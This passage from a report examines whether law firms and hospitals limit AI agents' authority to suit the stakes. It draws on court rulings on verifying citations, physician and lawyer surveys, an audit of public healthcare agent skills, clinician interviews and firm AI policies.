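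| Work | Minimum check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas for internal discussion | Depends on the tool and the task | Opinion 512 |
| Summaries of many contracts | Prior testing on a smaller set may be enough | Opinion 512 |
| Sorting documents for disclosure | Sampling, under a method that can withstand challenge | Court practice |
| Legal research used to advise a client | Comparison with authoritative sources | *Ayinde*, in England |
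| Court filing | Verification of every citation and the proposition it supports | *Farris*, *Ayinde* and Opinion 512 |

The Sixth Circuit applied the last of these duties to CoCounsel and cited the tests by Magesh and colleagues as a reason not to trust a legal product because of its name. It also held that Howe could not leave supervision of the AI's work to non-lawyer staff. Opinion 512 allows lawyers to check less in some tasks when they use a better tool, but in court they must verify citations regardless of the product's reputation.

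Under Opinion 512, managers must also set clear policies on permitted uses, and Sharp wants heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures that ensure compliance. Pinsent Masons already had a policy that warned about hallucinations and required human checking, but the firm evidently needed a way to tell whether people followed it. In *Munir*, an immigration tribunal warned that failures of supervision would probably lead to referral to the SRA, according to Slaughter and May. The tribunal also raised the risk of lawyers uploading confidential documents to open AI tools, which checking for accuracy does not address.

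These duties leave little room for an agent that files documents by itself. Singapore's 2026 framework for agents recommends human approval for final decisions in law, and Garfield's authorisation requires approval of every step. The English duty goes further in one respect by requiring lawyers to check research before they use it. A lawyer whose agent filed a brief that nobody had read would breach that duty even if every citation were correct. An agent could still search, compare quotations and prepare the filing without approval at each step, as long as it stopped before the document left the firm.

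The expected-cost rule would sometimes allow less checking than this, especially if a lawyer counted only her own losses. If a brief has 20 citations and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all at $300 an hour costs $500. The median sum recorded against a lawyer in the database's US cases is $3,000. If one unchecked brief in five contained a false citation and courts punished a quarter of those at the median, the expected penalty would be only $150. Suspension or a lost client would add to that, but courts respond inconsistently. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which the Seventh Circuit only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for an "astonishing number" of errors. A firm that relied on the threat of penalties could therefore decide that checking was not worth the time, and leave its clients, its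 opponents and the court to deal with its mistakes.

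## Surveys and audits of what organisations do

Judgments and pilot results describe a few organisations in detail. To find out whether hospitals and law firms in general give AI less authority when the stakes are higher, researchers have mostly asked the people who work there. One team instead examined the software that developers publish for medical agents.

### Use of AI and use of agents

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February. It asked which of 17 AI applications they currently use in their practice, and 72% of the 1,342 who answered chose at least one. JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* reports that 81% of physicians use AI, but that figure includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.

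The most common uses were summarising research and standards of care (39%) and drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Drafting can also be high-stakes work, since a discharge instruction that leaves out a blood thinner can do as much harm as a wrong diagnosis. Mohammad and colleagues put discharge summaries in their high-risk tier.

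The association did not ask whether a physician approves the output. This omission matters most for software that requests authorisation from insurers, because the software may submit a request before any clinician has read the case. Among physicians who thought this use was relevant to their practice, 43% already had such software or expected to start using it by the end of 2026.

Surveys of lawyers give different figures for AI use, partly because their questions differ. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) and Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) report use by individual lawyers. A survey by the software company 8am, described in LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), does the same. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) also covers use by organisations and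 separates generative AI from agents.

| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor's business | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law | More than 700 lawyers; published June 2026 | Legal news and research | 83% use AI at work |
| Law360 | Lawyers at firms and in companies, 2026 | Legal news | 70% of law-firm lawyers use AI at least weekly |
| 8am, in LawSites | More than 1,300 legal professionals, September–October 2025 | Software for law firms | 69% use generative AI for work |
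| Thomson Reuters | 1,514 legal, tax, risk and government professionals in 27 countries, October–November 2025 | Legal research and AI tools | 40% say their organisation uses generative AI, and 15% say it uses agents |

In the Thomson Reuters survey, 41% of law firms used generative AI and 16% used agents. Furman's *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI* reports that 18% of companies' legal departments used agents. Thomson Reuters drew the sample from its own lists and screened out people who were unfamiliar with AI, so the true shares may be lower.

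Even the figure for agents does not measure autonomy. Thomson Reuters told respondents that agentic AI completes multi-step tasks autonomously, and gave the example of a system that researches the law, drafts a document, looks for pitfalls and revises the draft without step-by-step guidance. Such a system could still pass every draft to a lawyer and be unable to send anything itself. The company also acknowledges that some respondents confused agents with ordinary generative AI.

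Interviews give a better idea of how much authority agents have. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare agents. It reports that these agents work under near-total human oversight because of safety, regulation and liability, although companies promote them as autonomous. Doctronic's pilot fits this description, since a doctor still had to approve every renewal seven months after launch. Such oversight does not match authority to stakes, because it applies the same caution to an appointment reminder as to a prescription for a blood thinner.

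### Autonomy and clinical impact in public skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. A skill might tell an agent how to turn a patient's blood-pressure readings into a weekly summary. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a 20 April 2026 snapshot of 58,159 skills that developers had shared on ClawHub, a public website. The researchers used one AI model to pick out the healthcare skills and removed duplicates, which left 557. They had GPT-5.4 read each skill's instructions and rate its autonomy, its clinical impact and several other features.

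Their autonomy scale has five levels: passive tool (L1), active assistant (L2), delegated executor (L3), supervised actor (L4) and autonomous agent (L5). These levels differ from those of Feng and colleagues. Clinical impact depends on whether the skill's output has no effect on health decisions, informs them, influences them or drives them. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

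| Clinical impact | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Share at L3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives decisions | 0 | 23 | 20 | 12 | 1 | 59% |
| Influences decisions | 2 | 80 | 110 | 59 | 0 | 67% |
| Informs decisions | 15 | 17 | 27 | 7 | 0 | 52% |
| No clinical impact | 21 | 47 | 87 | 29 | 0 | 63% |

Skills that drive decisions operate at L3 or above about as often as skills with no clinical impact. They operate at L4 or L5 more often, at 23% compared with 16%. If developers gave their skills less autonomy when the stakes were higher, the shares in the last column would instead fall from the bottom row to the top.

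33 skills combine the highest clinical impact with delegated action. That number probably overstates the danger, because an L3 skill finishes a digital task, such as writing an assessment, without acting on the outside world. On Liu and Liu's scale, many of the 20 at L3 would count as advice. The 13 at L4 and L5 are more worrying, but high stakes do not always call for approval. The single L5 skill is for emergencies in which the user may be unable to respond. It can share the user's location, alert contacts and call for help, all of which the user has authorised in advance. A false alarm wastes the rescuers' time, but the user could die if the skill had to wait for approval.

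Xu and colleagues also rated each skill's technical risk, which depends on the data it can reach and whether it can change or delete things. They rated only 8 skills as critical on this scale, while 307 influence or drive health decisions, so at least 299 of those 307 fall outside the top technical tier. The two measures differ because text alone can do harm. A skill that wrongly tells a woman on apixaban that ibuprofen is fine for her knee needs no access to her records and no permission to act, so a security check would find nothing wrong with it. The team does not report technical risk against clinical impact for each skill, so the strength of the relationship is unknown.

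Only 163 of the 557 skills include a disclaimer or a statement of scope. Without one, an agent has little indication that, for example, a skill meant for adults is unsuitable for a child. Xu and colleagues recommend that each skill come with a record of review, a version history and limits on its intended use.

The audit is weak evidence about hospitals. Patients and consumers are the main intended users of 37% of the skills, and clinicians are the main intended users of 20%. The most popular healthcare skill had 230 installations, and some of the others may have no users at all. One contributor wrote 80 of the skills, more than twice the number that combine the highest impact with delegated action, so one person's habits could account for much of the pattern. An AI model rated the skills from their instructions, and the team reports no check against human ratings. The audit does show that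 people who install a public skill cannot assume its developer has limited its autonomy to suit the stakes.

### What professionals would delegate

Between November 2025 and February 2026, researchers from Hamburg and Frankfurt interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about agentic AI (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026, *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*). They recruited participants through professional contacts and by writing to 30 clinics and departments. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and began with a standard explanation of agentic AI.

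Both groups were fairly comfortable with the idea of an agent that schedules appointments, writes documentation or coordinates referrals, but were more worried about clinical tasks that involve uncertainty, risk or professional judgement. So in principle they would match an agent's authority to the stakes of the task. However, they sorted tasks partly by whether they were labelled administrative, and that label can be misleading.

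The clinicians expected less paperwork and more time with patients, but they also expected that someone would have to monitor the agent, check its entries and deal with the cases it could not handle. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said. Another nurse worried about being unable to switch off after a shift while the system kept running in the background. A physician thought the agent would reduce paperwork but increase the mental load of supervising everything.

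The interviewees also expected to remain responsible for what the agent did. One physician said they would still have to face the patient and could not blame the AI. The fear is reasonable if a hospital lets software act overnight and holds the morning shift accountable. Mache and colleagues argue that professionals cannot take full responsibility for actions they are unable to observe, understand or interrupt. US physicians seem to share the concern. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, clear rules on liability ranked first on average.

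Few of the interviewees could have used such agents, so their answers are expectations. They also volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested in technology. Evidence from simpler tools partly supports those expectations. Mache and colleagues cite a 2026 review that found lower mental workload with software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, but mixed results for diagnostic and decision-support tools. A drafted note replaces writing the doctor would otherwise do, whereas a suggested diagnosis may give her something extra to check.

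Lawyers also distinguish between tasks. In a 2024 survey that Thomson Reuters describes, more than 95% of professionals thought it ethical to trust AI with basic administration, while fewer than 10% would let it represent a client in court or make the final decision on a complex matter. Only 17% of legal professionals were comfortable with AI giving legal advice, but 65% of tax and accounting professionals were comfortable with it recommending a tax strategy. The questions differed, but a bad tax strategy can also ruin a client, so professional custom may explain the gap as much as stakes do.

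### Policies and their enforcement

Professionals' views protect clients only if they turn into rules that people follow. 8am asked legal professionals about their firms' AI policies in its autumn 2025 survey:

- 43% said their firm had no formal policy and no plans for one.
- 24% said their firm was developing one.
- 10% described an informal or inconsistently enforced policy.
- 9% had a written policy that the firm actively enforced.

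Fewer than half of those who described having some kind of policy called it written and enforced. In addition, 54% said their firm offered no training in responsible AI use and did not plan to offer any.

The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) treats these figures as evidence of a governance gap. There probably is one, but 45% of the respondents practised alone and another 38% worked in firms of two to five lawyers, according to LawSites. A lawyer with no colleagues or staff has little use for a written policy, and whether she checks her citations matters more. Respondents were also judging their own firms, and nearly half were partners, who may be responsible for enforcement. 8am has an interest in the subject because it sells software to the firms it surveyed.

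Results from an Australian survey were more favourable. *More than 1 in 2 Aussie law firms have clear AI policies* (McNamara, 2026) reports that just over half of firms had a clear policy on which tools lawyers may use and when. Agile Market Intelligence, a research company, surveyed lawyers in private practice between 2 December 2025 and 11 January 2026. It asked whether they had received a clear policy, which is an easier standard for firms to meet than enforcing one. Pinsent Masons would have met this standard, even though its policy did not stop Lawyer A's invented rule.

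### Tasks that policies allow or bar

A policy can also be clear and well enforced without addressing the stakes of the work. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* describes the minimum the American Medical Association thinks a hospital's policy should contain. The examples of permitted uses are drafts of marketing materials, patient-facing communications, project outlines and research summaries. The example of a prohibited use is entering patients' health information into publicly available AI tools.

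This prohibition protects confidentiality but does not address the harm from a wrong answer. The list of permitted uses includes both a draft leaflet for a new car park and a draft reply to a patient about her medicines. Somebody presumably reads these drafts before they go out, but a hospital would need to specify who reads them and what they must check.

The association came closer to setting limits on authority at its 2026 annual meeting. According to JUCM, it adopted policies stating that AI used in patient care should operate under physician oversight, and that insurers should not use autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of a physician's review of coverage. The rule for insurers is fairly specific, but "physician oversight" could mean either approving an action beforehand or reviewing it afterward.

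Taken together, the association's toolkit and policies would leave a hospital with something like this:

| | Covered by the guidance | Left for the hospital to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Free to use | Drafts and research summaries | Which drafts need a clinician's approval |
| Under human control | AI in patient care | Whether approval comes before or after the action |
| Barred | Patients' data in public tools | Which clinical actions the software may never take |

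The right-hand column lists most of the points a permission record must cover. Dayos, the Singapore software firm, decided these points for its IT requests, but most of those requests were repetitive and easy to undo.

### Unapproved tools and unasked questions

Rules about authority also have no effect on AI tools that staff use without their organisation's knowledge. In March and April 2026, Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,816 professionals in law, tax, audit, compliance and related fields across 62 countries. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) reports that 34% used AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned, as did 41% of those who thought their organisation was moving too slowly on AI.

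People may be reluctant to admit to using unapproved tools, so the true share could be higher. But if an organisation has no policy, it is unclear whether any tool counts as approved. Thomson Reuters, as LawSites points out, sells professional AI tools as an alternative to public ones, so it benefits from alarm about unapproved use.

An unapproved chatbot in a browser usually cannot file a brief or send a prescription, so its autonomy is low. The danger is that confidential information leaves the organisation, or that a supervisor does not know to check for invented material. A complete ban might make the second problem worse if staff kept using chatbots in secret. A firm could instead approve at least one research tool and require lawyers to mark any passage it produced.

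Neither the American Medical Association nor Thomson Reuters reports how often professionals check AI output, what they check it against, or who chooses the model and its reasoning setting. Of the physicians surveyed, 55% want to be consulted about adopting AI tools and 30% want responsibility for it, but these figures don't measure the role they currently have. Who chooses the reasoning setting matters because more reasoning made one Gemini model much easier to mislead in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. A vendor could change the setting in an update without the doctor who approves the output ever knowing.

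Few organisations seem likely to have this information. Only 18% of respondents told Thomson Reuters that their organisation measures the return on its AI tools. The measures Thomson Reuters lists include cost savings, employee usage, client satisfaction and new business, but not errors.

Asking doctors and lawyers how carefully they check would be unreliable, since few will admit to approving work they have not read. Software could record how they check instead. For each blood-thinner renewal, a clinic could log the model version, the reasoning setting, how long the doctor had the case open, and whether she looked at the kidney result. An outside auditor could then compare the logs with the clinic's policy and with the number of planted errors its doctors caught. A doctor who spends ten seconds on one renewal may still have made the right decision, but if she spends ten seconds on most of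 an afternoon's cases and misses half the planted errors, the clinic has a problem that a survey would not have found.
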